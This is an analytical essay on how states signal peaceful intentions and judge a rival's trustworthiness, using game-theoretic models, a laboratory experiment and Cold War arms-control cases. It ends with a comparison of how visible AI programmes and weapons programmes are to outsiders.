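If only 10% of exploitative states would make the gesture, trust should rise to about 86%:

0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86

Only the second signal makes cooperation worthwhile, because an exploitative state is less likely to send it than the first. Peaceful states are equally likely to send either signal. This calculation applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

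Several clues together may be a reliable guide to a state's intentions even if each is only slightly informative. *Against Optimism*, a chapter in which Rosato answers his critics, lists this among their arguments. In the example, three of the weaker gestures would raise trust from 40% to 69%, just enough for cooperation, but only if the gestures are independent of one another. An exploitative state that was willing to fake the first gesture would probably fake the next two as well, so they would add very little.

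### Stakes that are low, but not too low

A cooperative act signals peaceful intentions only if it is risky enough to deter an exploitative state but safe enough for a peaceful one to attempt. Offensive realists argue that few acts, if any, meet both conditions.

Kydd answered with a model in which two states play two rounds. The first round is a smaller version of the second, so each state can risk a little before it risks a lot. Peaceful and exploitative states lose equally if a rival exploits them, but only an exploitative state gives up a gain by cooperating. A peaceful state is therefore always somewhat more willing to cooperate, and there must be some level of first-round stakes at which peaceful states cooperate and exploitative ones don't. In a later book, which Yoder and Haynes quote, Kydd wrote that peaceful states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

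Using the earlier numbers, suppose an exploitative state has the same values as a peaceful one, except that it prefers exploiting a cooperative rival (4) to cooperating with it (3). Each state trusts the other at 40%. In the second round, a peaceful state will cooperate only if both states cooperated in the first, and an exploitative state will not cooperate.

If the first round is worth less than half as much as the second, an exploitative state will pretend to be peaceful, giving up a small immediate gain for the chance of a larger one later. If the first round is worth more than the second, a peaceful state will find it too risky to cooperate. Between those limits, peaceful states cooperate in the first round and exploitative ones don't, so a single round is enough to tell them apart.

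The usable range shrinks quickly as trust falls:

| Initial trust | Lowest first-round stakes that deter faking | Highest first-round stakes a peaceful state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% of the second round | 100% of the second round |
| 20% | 22% | 29% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 11.8% |

Kydd is right that some suitable level of stakes always exists in this model. But two very distrustful governments would have to set the stakes more precisely than any real negotiation allows. They would also have to agree on how much the later issue was worth, and each would have to guess how the other valued it.

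### Going first

Often one state has to move before the other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that this can make cooperation easier. A first mover that defects openly can expect its rival to defect in return, so it can't hope to exploit the rival's cooperation. With the same numbers as before, defecting first is worth 2 for certain and cooperating first is worth 4*t*, so the first mover needs only 50% trust to cooperate, instead of 67%.

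That advantage disappears if going first means putting more at risk. A state that withdraws its troops first may be exposed for months before its rival responds. If this lowers the value of being exploited from 0 to −2, the first mover again needs trust of 67%, and at −6 it needs 80%. A large opening concession may be more convincing than a small one, but a government has to trust its rival more to make it.

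The rival may also misread the gesture. If it mistakes one cooperative act in four for a hostile one and retaliates, the first mover's threshold rises from 50% to 67% even with the original stakes.

A single mistake of this kind can greatly reduce trust. Suppose a government is 80% sure that its rival is peaceful. It knows that a peaceful act looks hostile one time in ten, and that an exploitative state always acts in a hostile way. After seeing one apparently hostile act, the government should lower its trust to 29%. This reasoning is correct, but it produces a false alarm if the rival was peaceful.

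In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of repeated encounters, two peaceful states eventually learn to trust each other if both can see how each act was perceived. If they can't, a state whose peaceful gesture was misread does not know why its rival has turned hostile, and the two can become stuck in permanent conflict. Kydd had concluded from a simpler model that spirals of mistrust between two peaceful states probably account for few conflicts. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that when encounters are repeated, such conflicts can be fairly likely even if misreadings are very rare.

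When Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan as Speaker of the US House of Representatives, most Americans thought the visit fitted the existing arrangements over the island, while China saw a significant escalation. A government can sometimes correct such a misunderstanding by telling its rival how it interpreted the act. But the rival may not believe the explanation, because an exploitative state could also claim to feel threatened in order to win a concession.

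### Kydd's game in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all of them undergraduates. A computer paired them at random and gave each player either peaceful or exploitative incentives. Players knew their own type and the chance (one third, one half or two thirds) that their partner was peaceful. They played two rounds, with the first worth between 20% and 200% of the second. After the first round, they guessed their partner's type and earned 50 cents if they were right. In the second round, two peaceful players earned $1 each if both cooperated and 33 cents each if both defected.

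The model correctly predicted the direction of the results. When first-round stakes were lowest, fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated were peaceful. When stakes were highest, nearly 85% of cooperators were peaceful, but peaceful players cooperated less often. Pairs of peaceful players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were in between.

The players still cooperated much less than the model predicted. For 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the model predicted that two peaceful players would always cooperate in the second round. With all levels of trust combined, the actual cooperation rate never rose much above 40%. It peaked at 54% even when each player had a two-thirds chance of being peaceful. When that chance was one third, peaceful pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time, even at middling stakes.

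Some players were more suspicious than the evidence justified. Peaceful players defected in the first round 43% of the time when they would have done better to cooperate. For example, with high trust and a first round worth 60% of the second, they would have earned an average of 91 cents by cooperating and 65 cents by defecting. Among peaceful players for whom opening with cooperation made sense, those who defected were less trusting after seeing a partner cooperate than those who had cooperated themselves. The defectors guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the cooperators.

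Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism is wrong about how rational states must behave, but that it describes how some people do behave. Cooperation was in some ways easier in their laboratory experiment than in real diplomacy, because the students who played knew the odds and the payoffs and could not misread a move. It was harder in other ways, because they could not talk to each other and had much less time than governments do to study a rival's concession.

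### Whom does a concession convince?

In Kydd's model, both sides can see how costly a signal is. In practice the receiver has to judge the cost, and people judge it differently. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Doves, who needed reassurance least, found the signal more convincing than hawks did and were the most likely to change their minds, so the same concession pushed the two groups further apart.

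A hawk who thinks an exploitative Iran would have signed the agreement just as readily may be right to learn nothing from it. But if he thinks so only because he already distrusts Iran, he would learn nothing from any concession. A government trying to reassure its rival may therefore win over officials who already favoured cooperation but not those who could block it.

Americans also seem to believe bad news about a foreign state more easily than good news. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of the US public, found that people saw mobilising a small part of an army as a credible sign of aggression, but did not see removing even a large part as conciliatory. Some of this caution is reasonable, because a state can send its troops back. But if officials react the same way, a peaceful state would have to make many conciliatory moves to offset a single threatening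 one.

*Getting Your Message Across*, a doctoral dissertation, argues that policymakers believe an adversary's reassurance when its leaders have risked their own political position to offer it, by giving up some control over politics at home. This would help explain why some expensive gestures fail, since a leader can spend a great deal of the state's money without risking his own position.

### Words and deeds from a rising power

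Powers and Strange examined how Americans respond when a rising power offers reassurance in words, actions or both. In 2021 they surveyed 813 people working at American foreign policy think tanks and advocacy groups, and 551 members of the public. China was their motivating example, but the survey described an unnamed, fast-growing country that was not a democracy and would probably be much more powerful in 25 years.

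Some respondents read that the country followed international standards for foreign aid by coordinating with other donors, hiring local workers and publishing details of its spending. Others read that its aid mostly helped elites and that it published few details. The researchers separately varied whether the country's leaders said they were satisfied with international economic institutions or demanded more power in them.

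The country's actions affected opinions much more than its leaders' speeches did. Among the foreign policy professionals, 56% saw the country as a threat to American security if it ran its aid badly, but only 30% did if it ran its aid well. When its leaders complained in their speeches, 46% saw a threat, compared with 39% when the leaders said they were satisfied.

When the country ran its aid well, the reassuring speeches reduced the share of professionals who saw a threat by about 15 percentage points, and had the same effect on the public. When it ran its aid badly, they had no detectable effect on how threatening it seemed. Reassuring words may therefore be useful to a state that has already behaved well, perhaps because they help observers interpret what they have seen.

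Reassuring statements from a country's leaders, however, did not significantly affect whether people would make concessions to it, while its behavior did. About two thirds of the professionals would let the well-behaved country have more influence in the main economic institutions, compared with 39% for the badly behaved one.

This experiment shows what people find reassuring, which may not be what distinguishes a peaceful state from an exploitative one. A patient exploitative state could easily run its aid programme well for 25 years while it grew stronger. Powers and Strange discuss this possibility, which they call a "long con". If the country in the experiment was running one, the respondents who felt reassured had missed a threat.

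### Intentions that change

Even a perfect signal reveals only what a state wants now, which Rosato's International Security brief treats as the deepest problem. Greater strength can also change what a state is willing to do. One letter in *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) argues that Beijing's tolerance for risk has risen with its capabilities, even if its goals have stayed the same.

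Suppose a signal has raised a government's trust to 86%, and each year there is a 3% chance that a peaceful rival will turn exploitative. Without new evidence, trust will drop below the 67% threshold in the ninth year. A peaceful state can slow this decline by choosing steps that later leaders could not quickly reverse. Scrapped missiles take years to replace, which gives the other side time to react, whereas a new leader can abandon a promise in a day. Rosato's objection is therefore strongest against signals that are easy to undo.

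How much a rival learns about a state's intentions depends partly on how the rival responds to that state's actions. A common rule is reciprocity, which means answering cooperation with cooperation and hostility with hostility. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* identifies a conflict between using this rule to secure cooperation now and building trust for later. Even an exploitative state has a reason to cooperate if it knows that any hostile act will bring swift punishment, so its cooperation is weaker evidence of its intentions. Two rivals could therefore stay at peace for years under strict reciprocity without becoming much surer of each other.

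Cooperation may also change what a rival wants. *Endogenous preferences, credible signaling, and the security dilemma* (2025) models this possibility, with the American policy of engagement with China in mind. If preferences can change this way, a peaceful state has another reason to cooperate first, and even to keep cooperating for a while after an unfriendly response, in the hope that its rival will come to value cooperation for its own sake. But if the rival is exploitative and does not change, each extra round of cooperation gives it another chance to take advantage.

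## When one side offered cooperation, did the other reconsider or take advantage?

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood published a plan for one superpower to start cooperating without waiting for the other to agree. He called it *GRIT*, short for Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, and described it as an arms race in reverse. One side announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out whatever the rival says, and invites the rival to reciprocate. If the rival does, the next step can be riskier, and if it doesn't, the first side tries other small steps without taking bigger risks.

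Osgood had been promoting the idea for some time. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961) reports that he told a student peace group that every military move in the Cold War produced a military reply and made each side look more frightening to the other. He reasoned that if the two governments copied each other's threats so readily, they might copy conciliatory acts too. Earlier that year the Soviet Union had returned the crew of an American RB-47 spy plane, and Kennedy had repeated that U-2 flights had stopped. Osgood noticed a marked change in how newspaper editorials portrayed the two countries, but editorials don't show whether officials changed their minds in private.

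GRIT is one answer to the problem in Kydd's signalling model, where a very small first step is easy to fake and a very large one is too dangerous. A government that starts small and gradually raises the stakes might find steps that are hard to fake but not too dangerous, without calculating the right size. But it decides how much to risk next from what the rival has done so far, so it must be able to tell whether the rival has really responded in kind.

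### Kennedy and Khrushchev, 1963

On 10 June 1963, less than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy gave a speech at American University in Washington. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitude towards the Soviet Union and announced that senior envoys would soon meet in Moscow to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests. He also promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't. He was familiar with Osgood's book, according to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*.

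Moscow responded within weeks. Ten days after the speech, the two governments agreed on a crisis hotline, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*. On 2 July Khrushchev publicly offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. He had refused to consider such a limited ban until late that spring, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on a text by 25 July, and their governments signed it on 5 August.

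This looks like GRIT working as Osgood intended, except that Kennedy gave up very little by making his promise. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, an internal account from 1963, gives part of the reason he made it. American officials believed that the Soviet Union was about to start another series of atmospheric tests, while the United States would not be ready for its own until summer 1964. A president who wanted only military advantage might have made the same promise, because he would give up nothing for a year while putting pressure on Moscow to cancel its tests.

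Both governments already knew that a test halt could serve this purpose. In 1954 Eisenhower told his advisers that accepting one could put the Russians "on the spot". The Soviet Union did much the same to him in March 1958 by announcing that it was stopping its own tests, and he agreed to join a moratorium that August. Khrushchev broke the moratorium in September 1961, so he knew from his own conduct how easily a government could abandon such a promise.

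Khrushchev already had reasons to want a treaty before Kennedy's speech. In December 1962 he wrote to Kennedy dropping his absolute opposition to inspections, and he accepted the Moscow talks before the speech, according to the Arms Control Association. But he would allow only two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted eight to ten, though Kennedy would consider as few as five. Khrushchev later wrote in his memoirs that if inspectors had come, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A ban that left out underground tests solved this problem, because other countries could detect explosions in the atmosphere without sending inspectors to the Soviet Union.

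A treaty was also useful to Khrushchev against China, which was quarrelling with Moscow and building its own bomb. The Wilson Center notes that he scheduled the test-ban talks for mid-July, when a senior Chinese delegation was in Moscow. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate Beijing as the one government refusing to cooperate. Soviet leaders also feared West Germany might acquire nuclear weapons, which a test ban could make harder. American diplomats had told the Soviet ambassador that a ban on atmospheric tests would help Moscow catch up in tactical nuclear weapons.

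The speech may still have helped. Khrushchev changed his mind about a limited ban between late spring and 2 July, although Western governments had been suggesting one since 1959. According to the August memo, he mentioned the possibility to the Belgian statesman Paul-Henri Spaak on about 14 June, four days after Kennedy spoke. But his secret messages with Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, and his worsening quarrel with China may also have influenced him.

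The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech quotes Khrushchev telling Harriman that it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. He said this on 26 July, the day after the negotiators initialled the treaty, and urged Kennedy to take the same positions even further. By then he had good reason to flatter Kennedy, so a record of him discussing the speech with his own colleagues in June would be much better evidence. Without one, the most likely conclusion is that Kennedy made it easier for him to accept a treaty he already had good reasons to want.

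The documents show a change of mind more clearly in Washington than in Moscow. On 13 June, officials preparing for the Moscow talks spent most of their time on an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, not on a partial test ban. Harriman was not optimistic about the trip, and others doubted that a partial ban would do much to stop other countries getting the bomb. Khrushchev's offer of 2 July led them to take a partial ban much more seriously.

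Neither side stopped developing nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the treaty on condition that testing continued underground, and both countries went on to test there routinely. The Soviet missile build-up of 1965–1970 soon followed, which fits Hines's finding that American actions and statements had little effect on the size of Soviet nuclear forces.

### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

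On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons. He did not make this conditional on what Moscow did. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its stocks, with American and foreign reporters watching, and began converting its laboratories to other uses.

At first the Soviet Union seemed to respond in kind. In 1971 it dropped its opposition to a British proposal for a treaty banning biological weapons, and in April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, after American and Soviet negotiators had removed the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site inspections. But at the end of 1971 the Soviet leadership had secretly approved a huge expansion of its own biological weapons programme, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014). The whole programme was illegal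 from 1975, when the treaty came into force. An American who saw only Moscow's public actions would have thought Nixon's unilateral restraint had succeeded.

Soviet leaders may have expanded their biological weapons programme because they didn't believe Nixon, because they saw an opportunity, or for reasons that had little to do with him. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas spent about a decade interviewing people who had worked in the programme, but the scientists they met had not taken part in the highest-level decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as warning that Russia has made it a crime to reveal information about the programme.

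Some evidence suggests that the Soviets did not believe the United States had stopped developing biological weapons. The Soviet scientists told the two researchers that they had all had to attend KGB briefings, where they heard that the United States was still developing such weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited a former American weapons site that was becoming a cancer research centre. He complained afterwards that the visit had been superficial.

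Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended, but they may not have passed this on. Military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals obtain money for new weapons. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the Soviet biological programme, probably argued that Washington had only moved its research into companies and universities. Even if Moscow had sent inspectors, they could not easily have disproved this, because the United States had so many laboratories.

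The United States also encouraged Moscow to disbelieve Nixon's announcement that the biological weapons programme was over. Since 1965 the FBI and the US Army had been giving Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons research. After the announcement, they used a double agent to report that the United States was secretly continuing to develop biological weapons. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, more than a year after the announcement, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

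It is uncertain how much this deception mattered. In their 2012 history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that it might have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book Details Soviet Plans for Germ Warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both claims could be true, because the deception might have increased Soviet anthrax production without affecting the decision to cheat. Leitenberg also points out that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception. That is weak evidence about 1971, since officials discussing the programme fifteen years later had little reason to recall why their predecessors had expanded it.

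The evidence that Soviet leaders saw an opportunity is also indirect. Zilinskas thinks they valued the chance to surprise their enemies with secret weapons that nobody could prepare for. Without inspections, they could probably keep the secret. He quotes Brezhnev as telling the Politburo in 1971 that Communists had "to string along with the capitalists for a while" but would continue their military programmes. If Brezhnev really said this, it suggests that he saw cooperation with the West partly as a way to gain time, but it doesn't show that he saw Nixon's renunciation as a particular opening.

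Zilinskas assigns much of the responsibility to an ambitious biochemist named Yuri Ovchinnikov. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected modern genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted to catch up, and apparently realised that the government would pay for new biology if it had a military use. He is said to have complained that nobody in the Central Committee would fund ten drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas thinks the remark may be apocryphal. Several scientists said he had no personal interest in biological weapons. As with the surplus missiles that kept Soviet factories busy, people who wanted resources helped create a threat that foreigners would naturally attribute to strategy.

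Nixon's decision could have strengthened the opposite side of the Soviet debate. In the late 1960s some defence ministry officials thought that the biological programme was ineffective and that a country with so many nuclear weapons didn't need it. The Americans had reached a similar conclusion about their own programme, which made renouncing it a weak signal of peaceful intent. A suspicious Soviet general could reasonably say that an aggressive state with a large nuclear arsenal might also give up weapons it considered useless.

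The renunciation also could not reassure Moscow about China. The Soviet Union and China had fought on their border in 1969, and a significant proportion of the Soviet scientists thought China was the programme's intended target.

Moscow clearly exploited the treaty, since it accepted a ban that Washington was observing and then secretly violated it. The case that Nixon's restraint caused the expansion is much weaker. The Soviet programme dated from 1928, and new genetic techniques were making Soviet scientists and officers eager to enlarge it. Moscow might well have expanded it even if the United States had kept its weapons.

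Zilinskas also noticed that the words "biology" and "biological" appear nowhere in the two volumes of interviews by Hines and his colleagues. The interviewees seemed remarkably candid about nuclear strategy, but they gave no hint of the illegal biological weapons programme. It was so secret that many of them may have known nothing about it, though Zilinskas thinks some must at least have known about a defection from it.

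### Gorbachev's offers

When Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, he inherited the biological programme and a nuclear arms race the country could hardly afford. That August he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration saw this mainly as propaganda and kept testing. The Soviet Union resumed testing after about a year and a half. The halt had been easy to reverse, and Moscow had ended an earlier one in 1961.

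Gorbachev had more success when he offered to destroy missiles and let foreigners check. The INF treaty of December 1987 eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the SS-20. The Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States and agreed to the kind of on-site inspections Khrushchev had feared. Gorbachev made substantial concessions on both verification and shorter-range missiles (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2008, *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island*).

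By then Reagan saw the Soviet Union differently, though Yarhi-Milo thinks his friendly meetings with Soviet leaders did as much to change his mind as their concessions did. His new view was not enough to produce the next treaty. In the spring of 1988 Gorbachev pressed for an agreement to halve long-range nuclear weapons. George Shultz, the secretary of state, saw an opportunity, but the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, and the national security adviser, Colin Powell, wanted to go slowly. The US Navy refused to let Soviet inspectors check its sea-launched cruise missiles. The vice-president, George H. W. Bush, was running for president and needed conservatives' support, so he wasn't eager for progress on arms control either.

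In June 1988 Georgy Arbatov, one of Gorbachev's advisers, cautiously suggested that Moscow might cut some of its forces in Europe on its own. That summer the Soviet leadership still expected any large cuts to be mutual. But Washington didn't respond to its other proposals, so in late October Gorbachev decided to make deep cuts without asking for anything in return. This went against Osgood's advice to take bigger steps only after the rival had reciprocated.

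On 31 October Gorbachev told his advisers that he wanted to give a speech that would be "Fulton in reverse", referring to Winston Churchill's 1946 speech in Fulton, Missouri, which warned of an "iron curtain" across Europe. Three days later he told the Politburo that the cuts would be unilateral but left out the numbers, apparently to deny opponents a chance to object. He was worried about money as well as foreign opinion, and said the Soviet Union was spending more than twice as much as the United States on its military.

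On 7 December Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 people, about a tenth of their strength, and withdraw troops and tanks from Eastern Europe.

Two weeks earlier, the American intelligence agencies had judged that Moscow would prefer mutual reductions, and that negotiating them with NATO could take years. They thought a small unilateral gesture was possible, such as withdrawing some troops from Hungary. They also warned that the Soviet Union might reorganise its forces to fight NATO more effectively and then present this as a reduction.

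As Gorbachev was speaking, Doug MacEachin, head of the CIA's office of Soviet analysis, was testifying to a Senate committee behind closed doors. He expected Gorbachev to spend less on the military but dismissed reports of very large cuts as unfounded. When news arrived that Gorbachev would cut 500,000 troops, MacEachin admitted that if his analysts had predicted such a figure a week before, "we would have been told we were crazy". They had struggled to get anyone to consider even a cut of 50,000 or 60,000. The official estimate therefore partly reflected what analysts thought their superiors would accept.

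Gorbachev met Reagan and Bush, now the president-elect, on Governors Island in New York harbour immediately after the speech. He hoped to keep the negotiations going under Bush. According to the American transcript, Reagan said he'd had a brief report on the speech and that it sounded good to him. Bush said he would need a little time to review the issues.

Bush's advisers were more suspicious than Reagan's had been. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, later wrote that the speech had created optimism with a "largely rhetorical flourish". He opposed an early summit because he thought Gorbachev would use the good feeling it produced to weaken Western resolve. Some officials suspected a plan to separate the United States from allies such as West Germany, and Soviet conventional forces in Europe would still be larger than NATO's after the cuts, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center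 for History and New Media's *National Intelligence Council Memorandum, Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals*.

Western governments had reasons to hesitate besides doubt about Gorbachev's sincerity. At the time of the speech, senior Italian officials complained to the American envoy Paul Nitze that defence spending would be harder to maintain if people believed the Soviet threat was shrinking, according to American cables later published by the National Security Archive. The officials would have faced this problem even if they had been certain that Gorbachev meant what he said.

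In April 1989 American analysts were still divided over Gorbachev's intentions. Some thought he mainly wanted a "breathing space" and that Moscow might return to confrontation once its economy recovered. Others thought he had fundamentally changed how the Soviet Union defined its interests. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency also questioned what his promised 14.2% cut in military spending would amount to. They couldn't tell which year's spending he was using as the baseline, or whether the cut allowed for inflation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Must Do More to Reach Arms Cut Goal, U.S. Says*.

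Gorbachev could have cleared up some of this uncertainty by publishing the real military budget. But he had told the Politburo in November that if foreigners learned how much the Soviet Union was spending, its new foreign policy would "go to hell". In late December, he also objected when colleagues suggested announcing the size of the reductions. He was afraid that honest figures would make the country look threatening, but his secrecy gave American sceptics another reason to doubt him.

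Soviet economic troubles also made Gorbachev's cut of half a million soldiers a weaker signal. Suppose an analyst thought it 30% likely that Gorbachev had really changed Soviet aims, and 70% likely that he only wanted a breathing space. Suppose also that a Soviet Union with changed aims would make such cuts 60% of the time, and one seeking a breathing space would make them 30% of the time, because it also needed to save money. After the speech, the analyst should raise the probability that Soviet aims had changed from 30% to 46%. If the economy had been healthy, a government with unchanged aims would have had much less reason to cut its army. If the chance of it doing so had been only 5%, the analyst should have raised the probability to 84%. These numbers are invented, but they show how two reasonable officials could disagree about what the cuts meant.

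Bush and Gorbachev did not meet again until December 1989, a year after Governors Island and a few weeks after the fall of the Berlin Wall. They signed the treaty on long-range weapons in 1991. That autumn Bush ordered the withdrawal of many tactical nuclear weapons without waiting for an agreement, and Gorbachev immediately reciprocated. This exchange was very close to what Osgood had recommended, but by then the Soviet Union was falling apart.

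Savranskaya and Blanton argue that Bush wasted at least a year when he could have made dramatic arms reductions, and that Soviet records prove the more hopeful analysts right. The records do support those analysts about Gorbachev's aims in 1988. But American officials also had to judge whether his policies would last. Many Soviet officers resented the cuts, and in August 1991 hardliners tried to overthrow him. Scowcroft was wrong to call the speech mostly rhetoric, but he had grounds to worry that another leader might reverse it. That risk was also a reason to sign binding agreements while Gorbachev was still in power.

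The Soviet biological weapons programme complicates the picture. In October 1989 the head of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain and told his interviewers about it. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Gorbachev repeatedly denied to Bush, Margaret Thatcher and the American secretary of state, James Baker, that it existed, although Politburo papers prove that he knew about it, according to Leitenberg. The Politburo had been discussing it since 1986 under the name "Special Problems".

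Gorbachev may have been too weak politically to confront the generals, who also lied to him. But while he was withdrawing tanks from Europe, he was also concealing an illegal biological arsenal from the governments he was trying to reassure. An American who believed all or none of what he said would have misjudged either the biological threat or the troop cuts.

Gorbachev's offers also influenced his own government. Anatoly Chernyaev, his foreign policy adviser, recalled that the enthusiastic response to the UN speech made Gorbachev more confident about breaking with old policies. Most of this enthusiasm came from the press and the public. If Chernyaev is right, a conciliatory move can strengthen the leader who makes it even when the rival government hardly responds.

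### What separated the outcomes

The five offers produced quite different responses:

| Offer | Response | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's speech and test halt, June 1963 | Khrushchev proposed a limited test ban | 22 days | Deliberations probably shifted |
| Nixon's renunciation, November 1969 | Moscow signed a treaty and secretly expanded its programme | About two years | Exploited |
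| Soviet test halt, August 1985 | Washington kept testing | No change in about 18 months | Ignored |
| Soviet concessions in the INF treaty, 1987 | Reagan signed, and he and Shultz grew more trusting | Months | Deliberations shifted |
| Soviet troop cuts, December 1988 | Analysts disagreed and Bush waited | A year until the next summit | Ignored at first |

How much a leader gave up doesn't explain much of this pattern. Kennedy gave up almost nothing and had a treaty within two months, while Gorbachev gave up half a million soldiers and waited a year for a meeting. The size of a concession should matter more when the rival is using it to judge the other side's intentions. Khrushchev may not have been doing that, because he could accept a limited test ban without trusting Kennedy.

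Verification seems more important, at least in preventing exploitation. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests, and the INF treaty let inspectors watch missiles being destroyed. The Biological Weapons Convention had no comparable verification, and Moscow violated it for more than 14 years before a defector revealed how much it was hiding.

Demanding inspections in 1972 might have prevented a treaty. A Soviet refusal would have given Washington only limited evidence of Soviet intentions, because the Soviet Union also refused inspectors when it merely wanted to hide its weakness, as Khrushchev had in 1963. Inspectors might also have missed secret work in a country with so many laboratories.

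The people in power mattered too. Gorbachev's intentions did not change when Bush replaced Reagan, but he had to win over the White House again. His rapport with Reagan did not sway Scowcroft, who had seen the INF treaty signed and still wanted more proof. A rival that builds trust through personal meetings therefore risks losing much of it at the next election.

Domestic needs helped bring about cooperation in 1963 and 1988, when Khrushchev and Gorbachev had their own reasons to limit parts of the arms race. But in 1971 the ambitions of Soviet scientists and officers worked against it, and Nixon's gesture offered them nothing to replace the money and prestige of a large secret programme.

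Three historical cases are too few to establish how much each of these influences matters. Even if cost, verification, leadership and domestic need could each only be favourable or unfavourable, they could combine in sixteen ways, and the cases contain only five offers. All five passed between the same two countries, and they were not independent, because officials remembered the earlier offers when later ones were made. Historians also remember offers that led to treaties or scandals better than those that nobody answered.

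The records are also uneven. Washington's estimates and transcripts show who doubted Gorbachev when he made offers, and why. But historians have to reconstruct how Moscow weighed Kennedy's and Nixon's offers largely from memoirs, remarks to foreigners and interviews with people who were not in the room. The evidence is therefore weakest on whether American restraint ever reassured Soviet leaders or tempted them to cheat.

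## Is an AI programme easier or harder to read than a weapons programme?

Twice in the twentieth century the United States rushed to build a weapon because it thought a rival was close behind or already ahead. Both times the rival had done far less than Americans feared. A weapons programme needs factories, materials and thousands of people, so it ought to be easier to discover than a leader's private aims. AI programmes are also partly physical, but much of what a rival would want to know about them exists only as software.

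### Two mistaken races

Albert Einstein, Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and other scientists pressed for an American atomic bomb mainly because they feared that Germany was building one. But in June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the workers and raw materials for other weapons.

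Until late 1944, Washington didn't know that Germany was nowhere near building an atomic bomb. That year the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, used 0.4% of US economic output. The project continued even after Allied investigators in Europe learned how far behind Germany was. It brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner, and Soviet spies stole its secrets, so a race against Germany also helped the Soviet Union.

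The scientists were wrong about Hitler's plans, but not about his character. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they were right to urge the government on, given what they knew in 1942. Even a modest chance that Hitler alone would have the bomb justified a great effort to prevent that. Better intelligence would have helped soon afterwards by showing that the main reason to hurry was gone.

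In the late 1950s leading American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles and might use them for blackmail or even a successful first strike. Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting. The US Army and Navy doubted it, but had little influence. In 1961 a National Intelligence Estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, all at one site, when the United States had about forty.

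The imaginary "missile gap" led the United States to build missiles faster, which brought forward the time when a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. It is less clear whether the American build-up also caused the Soviet build-up of the later 1960s, given what Hines's witnesses said about the arms industry.

Reconnaissance could correct the mistaken belief in a missile gap because the missiles of that time needed large launch sites, which could be photographed. A rival's decision not to race may leave very little to see. Photographs could not have revealed Hitler's decision to put his resources elsewhere, for example.

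### What outsiders can see

An AI programme has some parts that are as visible as a launch site and others that are as hard to see as that decision:

| | Long-range missiles | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visible from outside | Launch sites, test flights | Data centres, power supply, published papers, released models |
| Hidden | War plans, stored missiles | Unreleased models, the purpose of a training run, military use |
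| Who builds it | The state and its arms makers | Mostly private firms with commercial customers |
| Civilian use | Little, apart from space launches | The same model can do office work and military work |
| Time for a lead to change | Years | Months, or less after a breakthrough |
| What an inspector could take away | A count of the missiles | Possibly enough to copy the model |

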